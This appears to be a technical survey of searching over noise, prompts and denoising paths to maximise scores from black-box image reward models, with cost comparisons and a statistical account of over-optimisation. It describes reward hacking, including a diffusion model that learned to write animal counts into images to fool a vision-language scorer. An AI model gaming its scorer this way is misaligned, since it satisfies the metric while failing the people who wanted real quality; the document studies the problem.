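# Optimising generated outputs against black-box reward models, and over-optimisation of learned scorers

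## Learned scorers, black-box access and over-optimisation

A program that generates images from text gives a different picture on every run, and some pictures are better than others. One way to get a good one is to generate many and have a second program, called a scorer, choose among them. The scorer takes an image, usually together with the prompt, and returns a number meant to reflect the image's quality. Papers also call it a reward model, verifier or metric. The score stands in for the target judgement, normally the preference of the people who will look at the image, which is impractical to collect for every image. The score and the target judgement agree only in part, so a search that raises the score far enough can end with images that people like no better than before, or like less. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

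Suppose a user has an image generator on her own computer and pays for scoring by the call. Replicate's *aesthetic predictor*, a hosted copy of a scorer from the non-profit LAION, costs about $0.00048 a run. She generates 100 images for one prompt, uploads them, receives a score for each and keeps the image with the highest score. The scoring costs about five cents. This procedure is called best-of-n, here with n = 100, and the number of images she may generate and score is her query budget.

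Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) tested almost this procedure with human annotators in *Pick-a-Pic*. For each of 100 prompts, they generated 100 images by combining 5 random starting points with 20 variations on the wording, then kept the top image according to each of several scorers. Annotators preferred the choice of PickScore, the team's own scorer, to an unselected image from the plain prompt in 71.4% of cases, to a random image from the pool of 100 in 82.0%, and to the image that a LAION predictor ranked first in 85.1%. The last two figures suggest that picking the top image by LAION score gained little or nothing over picking at random, though the study did not compare those two images directly.

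### How a scorer learns from choices

People find it hard to give consistent marks out of ten and easier to say which of two pictures they like more. Most preference scorers therefore learn from pairs. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If images A and B answer the same prompt and have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a person picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

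Equal scores give each image a 50% chance of winning, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. To train the scorer, developers show a neural network each recorded pair and adjust its weights to reduce −log P(winner over loser). *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used this loss on 136,892 comparisons. PickScore's loss has the same form, with a target of one half for each image where the user declared a tie. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) had the network output a mean and a spread for each image, because annotators contradict one another and a single score would not show this.

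The formula uses only differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary and a score of 1.6 has no meaning by itself. People's choices constrain the network only around the kinds of image they compared. The network will score any other image, but nothing in its training ties that score to what a person would think of the image.

### What the common image scorers measure

Several scorers build on CLIP, a pair of networks that turn a text and an image into lists of numbers (embeddings) in one shared space. CLIPScore is computed from the cosine similarity between the two embeddings to measure how well an image matches its caption. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) found in *Human Preference Score v2* that CLIP without further training predicts human preference poorly.

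The LAION aesthetic predictor does not use the prompt. It learned from people's ratings of how much they liked individual images, on a scale from 1 to 10, rather than from comparisons between pairs. The second version, which most papers use, is a linear function of the CLIP image embedding. The code in IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch* has five layers, but the non-linear steps between them are switched off, so together they compute a single weighted sum. According to Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, more complex versions had slightly lower error, but LAION chose the linear one because its makers thought its rankings looked best.

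This predictor was trained on three datasets, which contain AI-generated images, logos and competition photographs. Papers often say it was fitted to 176,000 ratings, but Schuhmann's account gives that figure for the AI-generated set alone. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, counted 428,632 training images in all, about 60% of them from the photography site dpchallenge.com. Fifty volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings of generated images. When Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on paintings, 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a painter of French street scenes, scored above 6.5, a common threshold for high quality, compared with one of 762 Picassos. The predictor's high scores go mostly to realistic views and portraits.

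ImageReward, PickScore and the Human Preference Score (HPS) all take the prompt into account and were trained on people's choices between images. ImageReward builds on BLIP, a network for images and text, and its annotators followed written criteria. PickScore is a version of CLIP that Kirstain and colleagues retrained on 583,747 choices by people who were making images for themselves. For the second version of HPS, Wu and colleagues retrained CLIP on 645,090 choices by contractors. The third version uses a larger vision-language model and 1.17 million comparisons.

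Two of these teams published how often various scorers agree with human choices on their own test data:

| | ImageReward test set (%) | Pick-a-Pic test set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50 | 56.8 |
| LAION predictor | 57.4 | 56.8 |
| CLIP | 54.8 | 60.8 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 61.1 |
| HPS, first version | – | 66.7 |
| PickScore | – | 70.5 |
| Another person | 65.3 | 68.0 |

Chance is higher in the second column because its scoring gives half a point for some ties. ImageReward does far better on its own team's data than on Pick-a-Pic, where it barely beats plain CLIP. PickScore's lead over human experts is less impressive than it looks because the experts were guessing the choice of a stranger whose intentions they did not know.

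Agreement varies widely around these averages. In *DPOK*, Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) found that ImageReward matched human labellers on 86% of pairs for prompts about colour, 74% for prompts about the number of objects, and 65% for complex prompts from real users. People also agree less with each other when the images are close in quality. In the data of Wu and colleagues, annotators agreed 93% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with the much weaker GLIDE, and 65% when comparing it with its predecessor. A search compares images from a single generator, so it probably works at the low end of that range, where the scorer has the least information for telling images apart.

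A newer kind of scorer is a general vision-language model, which can answer questions about an image. A developer can ask it for a rating, or ask it a yes-or-no question and use the probability of "yes" as the score. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) had such a model describe the image and scored how closely the description matched the prompt.

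All these scorers have blind spots. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) assembled 202 pairs of images in which only one image had a visible defect, such as a distorted object. ImageReward scored the defect-free image higher in about two thirds of pairs, HPS in about half, and the LAION predictor in 42%, which is worse than chance. Blind spots can also depend on the source of the image. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) lightened and darkened the skin in pictures of faces, changing nothing else. On AI-generated faces, the LAION score rose as skin got darker, and keeping the highest-scoring of only four candidates shifted the selected skin tone by about one step on a six-step scale. That shift disappeared on real photographs, so auditing a scorer on one kind of image may reveal little about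 how it will behave in a search over another kind.

### Two reasons for a missing gradient

A gradient gives, for every pixel, the rate at which the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. An optimiser can use the gradient to calculate how to change an image to improve its score. A black-box scorer returns scores but no usable gradient. This happens for two different reasons.

Some scores are not differentiable, so even someone with full access to the scorer has no gradient to use. Black and colleagues used an image's JPEG file size as a score. JPEG compression rounds numbers off and a file has a whole number of bytes, so a tiny change to a pixel either leaves the size unchanged or makes it jump. Object counts also either stay the same or jump, for example from three wolves to four.

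Other scorers are differentiable but are accessed through an API, an interface that takes an image and returns a number. The LAION predictor is an example when someone uses it through Replicate. Its code is open, so that user could instead download it and compute gradients directly. Outsiders can't do this with a company's private scorer, but they may be able to approximate its gradient with a similar open model, so secrecy may not be enough to protect a scorer.

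Memory use is another reason to avoid gradients. To improve the generator's input, a gradient has to pass back through every step of image generation. *Trust-Region Noise Search for Black-Box Alignment of Diffusion and Flow Models* (Schweiger, Cremers and Ram, 2026) reports tests in which a gradient-based method used about 25 GB of memory, compared with about 16 GB for methods that used only scores. The gradient-based method also reached lower scores.

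### From noise to image

The generator in these experiments is usually a diffusion or flow model. Both kinds start from source noise, a vector z of independent Gaussian random numbers, and turn it into an image in small steps. To train a diffusion model, developers add noise to real images in stages and teach a network to remove it; generation runs the stages in reverse. To train a flow model, developers commonly mix a noise vector x₀ with a real image x₁ as (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁ and teach a network to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀ from the mixture. Generation then follows the predicted velocity from noise at t = 0 to an image at t = 1. In the experiments of Schweiger and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.5 took 50 steps and SDXL-Lightning, a model built for speed, took 8.

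If the generator adds no fresh randomness along the way, the prompt and z determine the image completely. Write F for this map from noise to image at a fixed prompt, and R for the scorer. The search problem is then

z* = argmax over z of R(F(z)).

The generator and scorer together form a single black box that takes noise, z, as input and returns a score. The user with 100 images searched for a high score by drawing 100 values of z at random. Other algorithms use the scores so far to choose the next z.

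Taken literally, the formula allows z to have any length. For SDXL-Lightning, z has 65,536 coordinates, and a Gaussian vector with that many coordinates almost always has a length close to 256. A vector of a very different length is unlike the generator's training inputs and may not produce a recognisable picture. Practical searches therefore tend to keep z close to ordinary Gaussian noise, which also limits how much they can raise the score.

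### Pressure, Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Optimisation pressure is how strongly a procedure selects or changes outputs to raise the score. Researchers measure it in queries when they search and in training steps when they alter the generator. The KL divergence can cover both cases. It is the average of ln(p(x)/q(x)) over outputs x drawn from p, where q is the original distribution of outputs and p is the distribution after optimisation, and it is measured in nats. It is zero when the distribution has not changed. Discarding the lower-scoring half of all outputs makes each remaining one twice as likely, so the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Keeping only the top 1% gives ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Training methods often subtract a multiple of the divergence from the score to penalise movement away from the original distribution.

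Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe how this happens with learned scorers. Early in training, high scores correlate with real quality. Strong optimisation then moves the outputs into regions that the scorer's training data barely covered, where superficial features can dominate the score. Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms that differ mathematically.

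Over-optimisation means raising the score past the point where doing so still improves the target judgement. Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting a flaw in the scorer rather than by real improvement; some papers call this verifier hacking when it happens during a search. Many papers use the terms interchangeably, but two examples from Black and colleagues show why the distinction is useful. In the first, they trained a generator to make images with large JPEG files, and it ended up producing pure noise. The scorer was not flawed, since noise does compress badly, but the optimisation had continued past the point where anyone would want the result. The second example is reward hacking in the strict sense. They trained a generator on prompts asking for a given number of animals, with a vision-language model as the scorer. The generator learned to write the number into the picture,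 as in "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles, and the scorer accepted the text in place of the correct count.

### What would count as evidence

The evidence for over-optimisation is a score that rises with optimisation pressure while the target judgement of the same outputs stays flat or falls. A high score alone shows only that the optimiser works, and a comparison at a single level of pressure is not enough either. For example, Kirstain and colleagues found that people preferred PickScore's choice from 100 images to an unselected image, but that result does not show whether its choice from 10,000 would have done better or worse.

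Because human judgements are expensive, many studies use a held-out scorer, one that played no part in the optimisation. Black and colleagues, for example, trained on ImageReward and tracked the LAION score, which began to drop within 25,000 queries for the prompt "four wolves in the park". Such a drop is only weak evidence of over-optimisation. The LAION predictor gives low scores to whole styles of art that many people admire, so the score may have dropped because the style changed. Held-out scores can also rise while the pictures get worse. PickScore, HPS v2 and the LAION predictor are all built on CLIP, so if they share a flaw, all three could miss the decline.

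Tests with people are limited by their size. If viewers preferred the optimised image 55% of the time, a study would need roughly 800 independent judgements to have a good chance of telling that apart from an even split. If a small panel's results stay flat, the panel may have been too small to detect a change.

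## How search works when a scorer returns only a number

Search methods for black-box scorers repeatedly choose some noise vectors, generate an image from each, and use the images' scores to choose the next vectors. The methods differ in how they choose the vectors and in how much control they need over the generator. Some only need to run it again. Others need to set its source noise, change an image halfway through denoising, or compute gradients through its weights, even though they have no access to the scorer's internals.

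### Best-of-n and zero-order search

Best-of-n draws all its noise vectors in advance. No candidate depends on another's score, so a user with enough hardware can run all n at once. But this also means the scores never guide the choice of noise vectors, so someone who has already tried 100 images needs another 100 for an even chance of beating the best so far.

Zero-order search uses the scores to move. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, start from a random vector, the pivot, and look around it:

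```
draw a pivot z from N(0, I)
repeat:
    draw N vectors at distance λ from z
    generate and score an image from each
    make the highest-scoring vector the new pivot
```

The method is called zero-order because it uses only the function's values and no derivatives. A small search radius λ makes progress slow, and a large one reduces the method to random sampling. In tests on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, Ma and colleagues found that four neighbours per round were about enough.

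Schweiger and colleagues form each neighbour of a vector z as z + 0.1δ, where δ is fresh Gaussian noise. After 48 moves, these steps would make the vector about a fifth longer, so the researchers rescale it to the length of ordinary noise.

### Evolutionary search

Zero-order search follows a single pivot and can get stuck near a mediocre one. A genetic algorithm keeps a whole population of noise vectors, for example 16. Jajal, Eliopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Evolutionary Algorithms*, describe each generation as four operations:

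1. Evaluation: generate and score an image from every vector.
2. Selection: pick parents with high scores, for instance by drawing a few vectors at random and taking the best of them.
3. Crossover: build a child by taking each coordinate from one parent with probability p and from the other parent otherwise.
4. Mutation: add a little Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.1.

Coordinate-wise crossover suits diffusion models. Jajal and colleagues prove that if the two parents are independent Gaussian vectors, the child is also Gaussian. After a few generations the parents are mostly relatives, so the proof no longer strictly applies. The child still has the right length on average, because its expected squared length is p‖x‖² + (1 − p)‖y‖² for any parents x and y. Averaging two independent parents would give a vector with only 71% of the normal length.

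An evolution strategy keeps a probability distribution in place of a population. It draws n candidates z_i from a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation σ, scores them, and shifts the mean towards those that did well:

m ← m + (α / nσ²) · Σ r_i (z_i − m),

where α is a step size and r_i is the score, usually after subtracting the average. Many versions also adapt σ. The obvious starting point, a mean of zero and σ = 1, reproduces ordinary noise exactly, but it fails after a few updates. If σ falls to 0.5 while the mean is still near zero, every candidate is half as long as the generator expects. Jajal and colleagues ran into this problem early on and solved it by starting the mean at one random noise vector with a small σ.

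CMA-ES, an evolution strategy, also learns a covariance matrix that describes how coordinates should vary together. For 65,536 coordinates, the full matrix has 4.3 billion entries and takes about 17 GB in single precision. Schweiger and colleagues therefore used a diagonal version, which learns one step size per coordinate.

Jajal and colleagues recommend genetic algorithms for short searches and evolution strategies for long ones, because the population of their genetic algorithm, CoSyNE, soon becomes nearly uniform. Their results support the recommendation for short searches but not the one for long searches. After 50 steps, CoSyNE still led the best evolution strategy, with an average ImageReward of 1.78 against 1.74.

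Another experiment searched over rotations of one fixed noise vector, which preserve its length. To save computation, it rotated the noise only across its channels, of which Stable Diffusion 1.5 has four. Such a rotation has six free parameters, while the noise itself has 16,384 coordinates. CoSyNE still reached 1.53 this way, compared with 1.61 when it searched the noise directly, so much of the available gain may not require fine control over the noise.

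### Trust-region search

Schweiger and colleagues combine a random start with several local searches whose reach adapts to their success. With their settings for images, the procedure is:

1. Warm-up: spend 20% of the budget on random vectors, and make the best k = 15 the centres of k regions.
2. Proposal: for each candidate, draw a fraction p between 0.1 and 0.9, select about that share of the coordinates at random, and perturb only those.
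3. Evaluation: generate and score a batch of 20 candidates.
4. Resizing: multiply a region's width ℓ by 1.5 after three improvements in a row, and divide it by 1.5 after three failures, within limits of 0.05 and 2.4.
5. Re-centring: move the regions to the k best vectors found so far anywhere, and return to step 2.

A candidate from a region with centre c is

z = c + m ⊙ δ, with δ ~ N(0, (ℓ²/12) I),

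where m is a mask of zeros and ones and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The 12 gives δ the same variance as a uniform draw from a cube of width ℓ.

The mask allows larger perturbations by limiting how many coordinates of the noise change. On average, perturbing a fraction p of the coordinates within a region of width ℓ increases the squared length of the noise by a fraction pℓ²/12. Schweiger and colleagues saw images break up into visible noise beyond a width of about 1.6, but they could use widths up to 6.4 when they perturbed only 5% of the coordinates. If the 1.6 limit applies when nearly all coordinates change, the two limits correspond to similar increases in squared length, about 21% and 17%. The algorithm therefore allows wide regions only with sparse masks.

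The method is based on TuRBO, a Bayesian optimiser that keeps its regions separate. Schweiger and colleagues got better results by letting all regions gather around the best points. Resizing the regions made little difference on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where fixing their widths lowered the average ImageReward from 1.62 to 1.60.

Local methods also need a generator that adds no new randomness during denoising, because otherwise nearby noise vectors can produce quite different images. With this randomness added, trust-region search fell to 1.52, while best-of-n barely changed.

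### The cost of estimating a gradient

A more ambitious use of scores is to reconstruct the missing gradient. Take the current noise z, perturb it in q random directions ξ_i with a small step μ, and compute

ĝ(z) = (1/q) Σ [(R(F(z + μξ_i)) − R(F(z))) / μ] · ξ_i.

The search weights each direction by how much the score rises along it, then adds the weighted directions together. With enough directions, the sum approaches the true gradient, and an ordinary optimiser can follow it.

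An accurate estimate of the gradient takes many directions. For M coordinates and a score that is roughly linear over such small steps, the cosine of the angle between ĝ and the true gradient is about √(q/(q + M)). With M = 65,536 and q = 16 directions, the cosine is 0.016, an angle of 89 degrees, so almost all of the step is perpendicular to the gradient. Getting within 60 degrees takes about 21,800 directions. Perturbing the coordinates one at a time takes 65,537 queries, which costs $31 per step at Replicate's price for the aesthetic predictor. Zero-order search avoids this cost because it needs only a direction that raises the score, and for small steps about half of all directions do, but it climbs far more slowly than following the gradient would.

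A user who holds the generator's weights has a cheaper option. The noise affects the score only through the image x = F(z), so the chain rule splits the gradient into two factors: how the score changes with the image, and how the image changes with the noise. Back-propagation through the generator gives the second factor exactly, and only the first needs estimating. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, tried two ways of estimating it. One adds random noise to the image. The other, which they call Hybrid-2, perturbs the source noise and compares the resulting images x_i = F(z + μξ_i):

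Ĥ(x) = (1/q) Σ [R(x_i) − R(x)] · (x_i − x).

The program then holds Ĥ fixed and back-propagates the inner product of Ĥ and F(z), which gives the update for z. (The appendix of the paper prints an extra application of the generator in this formula, evidently a slip.)

To first order, the average of Ĥ is μ²JJᵀ∇R, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the image with respect to the noise. Ĥ is therefore only roughly proportional to the score's gradient at the image, although Tang and colleagues describe it as proportional. It gives more weight to image changes that need only a small change in the noise. This bias does no serious harm, because the final update still points towards a higher score on average.

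They compared the estimators on JPEG file size and on the LAION aesthetic score, which they treated as if it came from an API. To equalise the time per step, they gave the plain estimator 16 directions, the image-noise version 8 and Hybrid-2 only 4. Hybrid-2 improved both scores fastest and by the most. Adding noise to the image worked badly for the aesthetic score because the predictor is meant for clean images. Runs that used an exact gradient still needed far fewer steps.

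### Surrogate models

None of these methods remembers much. Zero-order search discards every score except the latest winner's, and a gradient estimate uses a batch of scores once. A surrogate is a cheap model of the scorer that the search fits to all the scores so far and can differentiate. The usual choice is a Gaussian process. Given scored images X = (x_1, …, x_N) with scores y, its prediction and uncertainty for a new image x are

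μ(x) = k(x, X) [K + τ²I]⁻¹ y,

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) [K + τ²I]⁻¹ k(X, x).

Here k measures the similarity of two images, K holds the similarities among the scored images, and τ² is the variance of the noise in the scores. The prediction for a new image depends most on the scores of similar images, and its uncertainty grows with the image's distance from all the scored images.

Tan, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Direct*, use the surrogate to set a target for each image. They take the current output x, move it a step along the surrogate's gradient to get a target x̂, and push the noise ε_k at every denoising step k in the same direction:

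ε_k ← rescale(ε_k + α(x̂ − x)).

Rescaling restores each noise vector's original length. The target may be a poor picture, but the generator turns the altered noise into a clean image resembling it. For common choices of k, the surrogate's gradient is a weighted sum of differences between the current image and images already scored. The search therefore moves only among combinations of scored images, which makes it workable in 65,536 dimensions but also means the first batches limit which images it can reach.

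Tan and colleagues used a real API, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, as their scorer. They chose 12 prompts that SDXL-Lightning handled badly, such as "A yellow reindeer and a blue elephant", and had Gemini rate from 1 to 5 how accurately the prompt described each image. Fast Direct scored close to 5 on all 12 within 50 batches of 32 images. They report that it needed 6 to 10 times fewer queries than Tang's noise optimisation and three methods that retrain the generator, but the comparison did not include best-of-n.

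Using fewer queries also requires more computation. Before scoring batch i, the algorithm regenerates its images i times to apply the guidance. Fifty batches therefore take 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 rounds of generation, or 40,800 images, to obtain 1,600 scores. The extra computation is worthwhile when the scorer is a paid service or a laboratory test, but not when it is a small network on the same machine.

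BREAD, which Hu, Sonker and colleagues (2026) introduced in *High-Dimensional Black-Box Optimization via Guidance Sampling of Diffusion Models* in November, aims at about 50 evaluations. It generates one image per round, queries its score and refits the Gaussian process. At each denoising step the generator's network already implies a prediction of the finished image. BREAD computes the gradient of

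μ(x) + λσ(x)

at that prediction and adds it to the denoising direction. The first term steers towards images with high predicted scores, and the second towards images the surrogate is unsure about, where a query will improve it most. A second version steers towards a chosen target score. Pixels are a poor basis for similarity, so BREAD can also learn a short list of features for k to compare, although features fitted to a few dozen scores could easily overfit.

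For a prompt about a giant sunflower blocking a girl's way down a hallway, the unguided image scored 0.31 on ImageReward. BREAD reached 1.75 in round 11, compared with 1.61 for guidance by ImageReward's exact gradient. One prompt isn't enough to rank the methods, but the plain gradient estimator couldn't achieve a result like that with so few queries.

### Search along the denoising path

BREAD acts while the image is still forming, and a search can do that without a surrogate. The path search of Ma and colleagues works as follows:

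1. Draw N noise vectors and denoise them part of the way.
2. Make M copies of each partial image and add different fresh noise to each copy.
3. Denoise all copies to a point slightly further along than before, predict the finished image from each, and score the predictions.
4. Keep the best N, and repeat from step 2 until the images are finished.
5. Return the finished image with the highest score.

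Resampling methods such as FK Steering generate a large set of images in parallel, and each partial image is called a particle. At chosen steps, they score the final image predicted from each particle, then copy particles with high scores and drop those with low ones. This saves computation because poor images aren't generated in full. But early predictions are blurred, so the method may drop a particle that would have become a high-scoring image.

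Resampling also uses many queries. In the configuration that Jajal and colleagues tested, FK Steering scored 128 particles at each of 41 steps, which is more than 5,200 queries per prompt, while best-of-n used 240. At Replicate's price, that is about $2.50 per prompt for FK Steering and 12 cents for best-of-n.

### Search over prompts

A company that offers its generator only through an API may not accept a noise vector. Some services accept a seed, an integer that fixes the noise, but seeds 7 and 8 lead to unrelated vectors, so a seed supports best-of-n and no local search. The user can always change the prompt, however. A simple search over prompts resembles a genetic algorithm in which a language model does the crossover and mutation:

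1. Ask the language model for eight rewordings of the user's request.
2. Generate four images from each.
3. Score every image against the original request, and average the scores for each wording.
4. Show the language model the best wordings with their averages, ask for eight new ones, and repeat.

The scorer must score each image against the original request because a rewording can drop the part that made the request hard. For example, "a fox on a train" is easier to satisfy than "a fox reading a newspaper on a train". Step 2 needs several images per wording because the starting noise may affect the result more than the wording does. If the service accepts seeds, using the same four for every wording makes the comparison fairer. Kirstain and colleagues did a single round of such a search when they generated a pool of images from varied wordings.

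### What 96 images buy

The compute used for generation is easiest to count in network evaluations, because each denoising step runs the generator's network once. Ma and colleagues gave each search 2,880 evaluations per prompt on FLUX.1-dev, an open model that takes 30 steps per image, which is enough for 2,880 / 30 = 96 complete images. The table divides the same budget among the methods, using the batch sizes from the papers. For methods that back-propagate, it uses Ma and colleagues' estimate that an image with a gradient takes about three times as much compute as one without.

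| Method | What the user must control | What the budget buys |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Nothing beyond repeated runs | 96 candidates, all in parallel |
| Zero-order, 2 neighbours | Source noise | 48 rounds of 2 |
| Genetic (CoSyNE) | Source noise | 4 generations of 24 |
| Trust-region | Source noise | 20 random images, then 3 rounds of 20 |
| Plain gradient estimate, 16 directions | Source noise | 5 steps |
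| Hybrid-2, 4 directions | Generator's weights | About 13 steps |
| Fast Direct, batches of 32 | Noise at every step | 64 scored images in 2 rounds |
| BREAD | Generator's weights | About 32 rounds of 1 |
| Resampling | Partial images | 96 particles, up to 2,880 scorer calls |
| Prompts, 8 wordings × 4 images | Prompt | 3 rounds |

Several of these methods would barely begin their search. Trust-region search would try about four candidates per region, so each region could change size at most once. Fast Direct's first batch is random, and its second batch would receive only one guided update.

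Ma and colleagues ran three of the methods at this budget on DrawBench, a set of 200 test prompts. With ImageReward as the scorer, the average score rose from 0.97 without search to 1.58 with best-of-n, 1.50 with zero-order search and 1.49 with path search. The order was the same with the LAION predictor. Best-of-n is the simplest of the three and scored highest, probably because their zero-order search began at a single random vector and spent its 48 rounds improving that one starting point. Best-of-n also has the advantage of finishing in one parallel round.

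### Measured efficiency at larger budgets

The ranking of methods changes when the search has more candidates and a better starting point. Schweiger and colleagues compared methods on the same 200 prompts, giving each about as much generator computation as 400 complete images require. Their zero-order search started from the best of 20 random vectors. The first two columns of numbers give the average ImageReward of the best image per prompt; the last two are for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

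| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL-Lightning | Scorer calls | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | −0.16 | 0.50 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Best-of-n | 1.44 | 1.54 | 400 | 208 |
| Zero-order | 1.50 | 1.59 | 400 | 215 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 1.56 | 1.67 | 400 | 227 |
| Trust-region | 1.62 | 1.66 | 400 | 227 |
| Fast Direct | 1.35 | 1.50 | 420 | 232 |
| FK Steering | 1.48 | 1.55 | 2,400 | 234 |
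| Diffusion Tree Sampling | 1.59 | 1.62 | 503 | 925 |
| OC-Flow (uses gradients) | 0.42 | 0.85 | – | 335 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, best-of-n achieves 90% of the best method's improvement, so more refined methods add at most the remaining 10%. Diagonal CMA-ES is slightly ahead of trust-region search on SDXL-Lightning and is also ahead on HPS v2, although Schweiger and colleagues write that trust-region search beats every alternative throughout. The two are close enough that either is a reasonable choice. Diffusion Tree Sampling, which explores a tree of denoising paths, performs nearly as well but takes four times as long because its steps are hard to run in parallel.

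Fast Direct ranked low partly because of how the comparison was set up. Schweiger and colleagues gave it six rounds, and its 420 calls match 20 images in each of 1 + 2 + … + 6 = 21 rounds of generation. Tan's algorithm would send only six of those 21 batches to the scorer, or 120 images. A comparison at equal numbers of queries could well come out differently, but nobody has published one between these two methods.

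Jajal and colleagues' comparison needs similar care. In the main test, CoSyNE scored 1.61 with 360 queries, while zero-order search scored 1.46 and best-of-n 1.41 with 240 each. In a second test, which matched running time more closely, CoSyNE scored 1.78 in 1,119 seconds and zero-order search 1.66 in 1,343 seconds. Best-of-n scored 1.37 with 2,500 images, less than the 1.49 that the paper reports elsewhere for 240 images from the same collection of prompts. More candidates can't lower the expected maximum, so the two best-of-n results presumably come from different prompts, and scores from one test should not be compared with scores from the other.

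Gradients can still be useful when they are available, despite OC-Flow's poor results. Tang and colleagues used exact gradients to raise the LAION score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 images from 5.37 to 8.59 in about five minutes, while best-of-n reached 6.53 in ten. They optimised the noise added at all 50 steps, more than 800,000 numbers, which gives finer control than optimising the source noise alone. Ma and colleagues found that gradient search on ImageNet started faster than zero-order search but had no clear lead when both methods used the same amount of computation. Gradients seem to help in long searches for an extreme score, though such a score may not be worth having.

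### When the scorer is an API

The comparisons above used scorers that run locally and always give the same decimal number for the same input. A commercial vision-language model accessed through an API is less convenient, and its weaknesses affect some search methods more than others.

**Noisy replies.** The same image and question can get a 4 on one call and a 3 on the next. Tan and colleagues set Gemini's temperature, which controls the randomness of its replies, to zero. That makes replies more repeatable but not more accurate. Averaging m replies divides the noise by √m but takes m times as many calls, so averaging makes sense only for the few best candidates. Noise affects gradient estimates most, because they divide a difference between two scores by a small step. With μ = 0.01, independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each score gives the estimated slope a standard deviation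 of about 14. Gaussian processes model noise explicitly through τ² and pool evidence from similar images.

**Coarse and tied ratings.** If 32 images are rated from 1 to 5, at least seven must share a rating. Once several candidates have a 5, best-of-n can only choose among them at random. Local methods can stall much earlier. If every neighbour of the pivot gets the same rating as the pivot, the search has no basis for choosing a direction, and a gradient estimate is exactly zero. Larger perturbations help, as does a finer question, such as a checklist of ten details in the prompt. If the API reveals the model's probability for each possible rating, the average weighted by those probabilities also gives a finer score.

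Asking a model which of two images is better avoids the coarse scoring scale, but the model may favour whichever image comes first. The standard remedy is to ask again with the order reversed and count contradictory answers as a tie. With 96 candidates, a knockout tournament then takes 95 comparisons, or 190 queries, while comparing every pair takes 9,120 queries.

Fast Direct's 1,600 queries would cost 77 cents at Replicate's price. Queries to a large vision-language model may cost much more, and then the number of queries determines which methods are affordable. Waiting time depends on how many rounds of queries have to run one after another. Best-of-n can send all its images at once, subject to the provider's rate limit, but BREAD has to wait for each score before it can start the next image.

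**Silent updates.** A provider can replace the model behind an API without changing its name. If the new model is stricter, a pivot scored last week may outscore better images scored today, and a surrogate fitted to both sets of scores will treat the change of model as a difference between images. Tan and colleagues requested a numbered version, gemini-1.5-flash-001, which prevents this for as long as the provider keeps that version running. A user without that option can score a fixed set of reference images at the start of every session. If the reference scores have changed, earlier scores are no longer comparable with new ones, and the user has to rescore the best candidates before continuing the search.

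## Theory of selection on an imperfect score

A search returns an image with a high score. How much better that image really is depends on how large the scorer's errors get and whether they occur more often on bad images than on good ones.

### Independent error

Let X be an image's true quality, meaning the average preference of the intended viewers, and write its score as

S = X + Z,

where Z is the scorer's error. Suppose first that X and Z are independent normal variables with mean zero.

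Choose a number b so that X − bS is uncorrelated with S. Since Cov(X, S) = Var(X), this requires

b = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

Because S and X − bS are jointly normal and uncorrelated, they are independent, so the average of X − bS stays at zero however strongly a user selects on S. An image with score s therefore has expected quality bs, and a search that raises the average score by g raises average quality by bg.

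When n = 96 and X and Z both have variance 1, the score has a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 96 standard normal draws averages 2.49, so the winner's score averages about 3.5. Half of that is real and half is error, so true quality rises by about 1.8. A perfect scorer would have raised it by 2.5, so the imperfect scorer delivers 71% of the possible improvement. The winner outscores a fresh image from the generator 99% of the time and is truly better about 92% of the time.

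We can roughly check the equal variances against published agreement figures. Individual viewers also differ from the average, so we give each viewer's judgement of an image its own independent error with variance 1. Two judgements with correlation r rank a random pair the same way with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. Here r is 1/2, so two viewers should agree on 67% of pairs, as should the scorer and a viewer. On the ImageReward test set, the rates were 65.3% and 65.1% respectively. With the same variances, viewers should prefer the best of 100 images to a random one 83% of the time, and Kirstain and colleagues observed 82.0% for PickScore. Other variances might fit too, and the figures come from two different scorers, but the simple model fits surprisingly well at this level of selection pressure.

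The share b also depends on the generator. If its images for a prompt are very similar, Var(X) is small, but the scorer's errors may be as large as before. If Var(X) is a quarter of Var(Z), only 20% of the score gain is real.

### The optimiser's curse

The gap between 3.5 and 1.8 is an example of a general problem in decision-making. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that the option with the highest estimated value will on average fall short of its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. If three options are all worth zero and their estimates have standard normal errors, the highest estimate will exceed the true value by 0.85 on average.

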